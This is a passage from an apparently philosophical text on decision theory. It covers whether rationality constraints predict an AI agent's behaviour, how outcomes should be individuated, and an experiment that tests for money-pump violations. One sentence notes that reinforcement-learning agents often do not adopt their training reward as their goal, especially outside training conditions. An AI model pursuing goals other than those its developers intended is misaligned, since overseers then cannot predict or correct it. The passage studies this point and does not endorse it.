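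Gustafsson and Broome can use a limit on what an agent may rationally value to criticise Herb for caring which shares he turned down, but the limit doesn't predict that he will stop caring. A machine might likewise end up valuing something that no rational agent should value, so the limit would help us predict its behaviour only if we already knew that the machine would conform to it.

So the predictions depend mostly on how the outcomes are defined, and the evidence for how to define them has to come from the machine itself. Its training provides some evidence. Levine notes that reinforcement learning, the main method of training AI agents, scores their acts with an explicit numerical reward. But a trained agent often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal, especially in situations unlike those in training. An experimenter could also let a machine reach the same final holdings by several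 routes and see whether the route affects what it will pay. If it doesn't, the experimenter has a reason to leave the route out of the outcomes, and paying to end up with the holdings it started with would then count as a violation.
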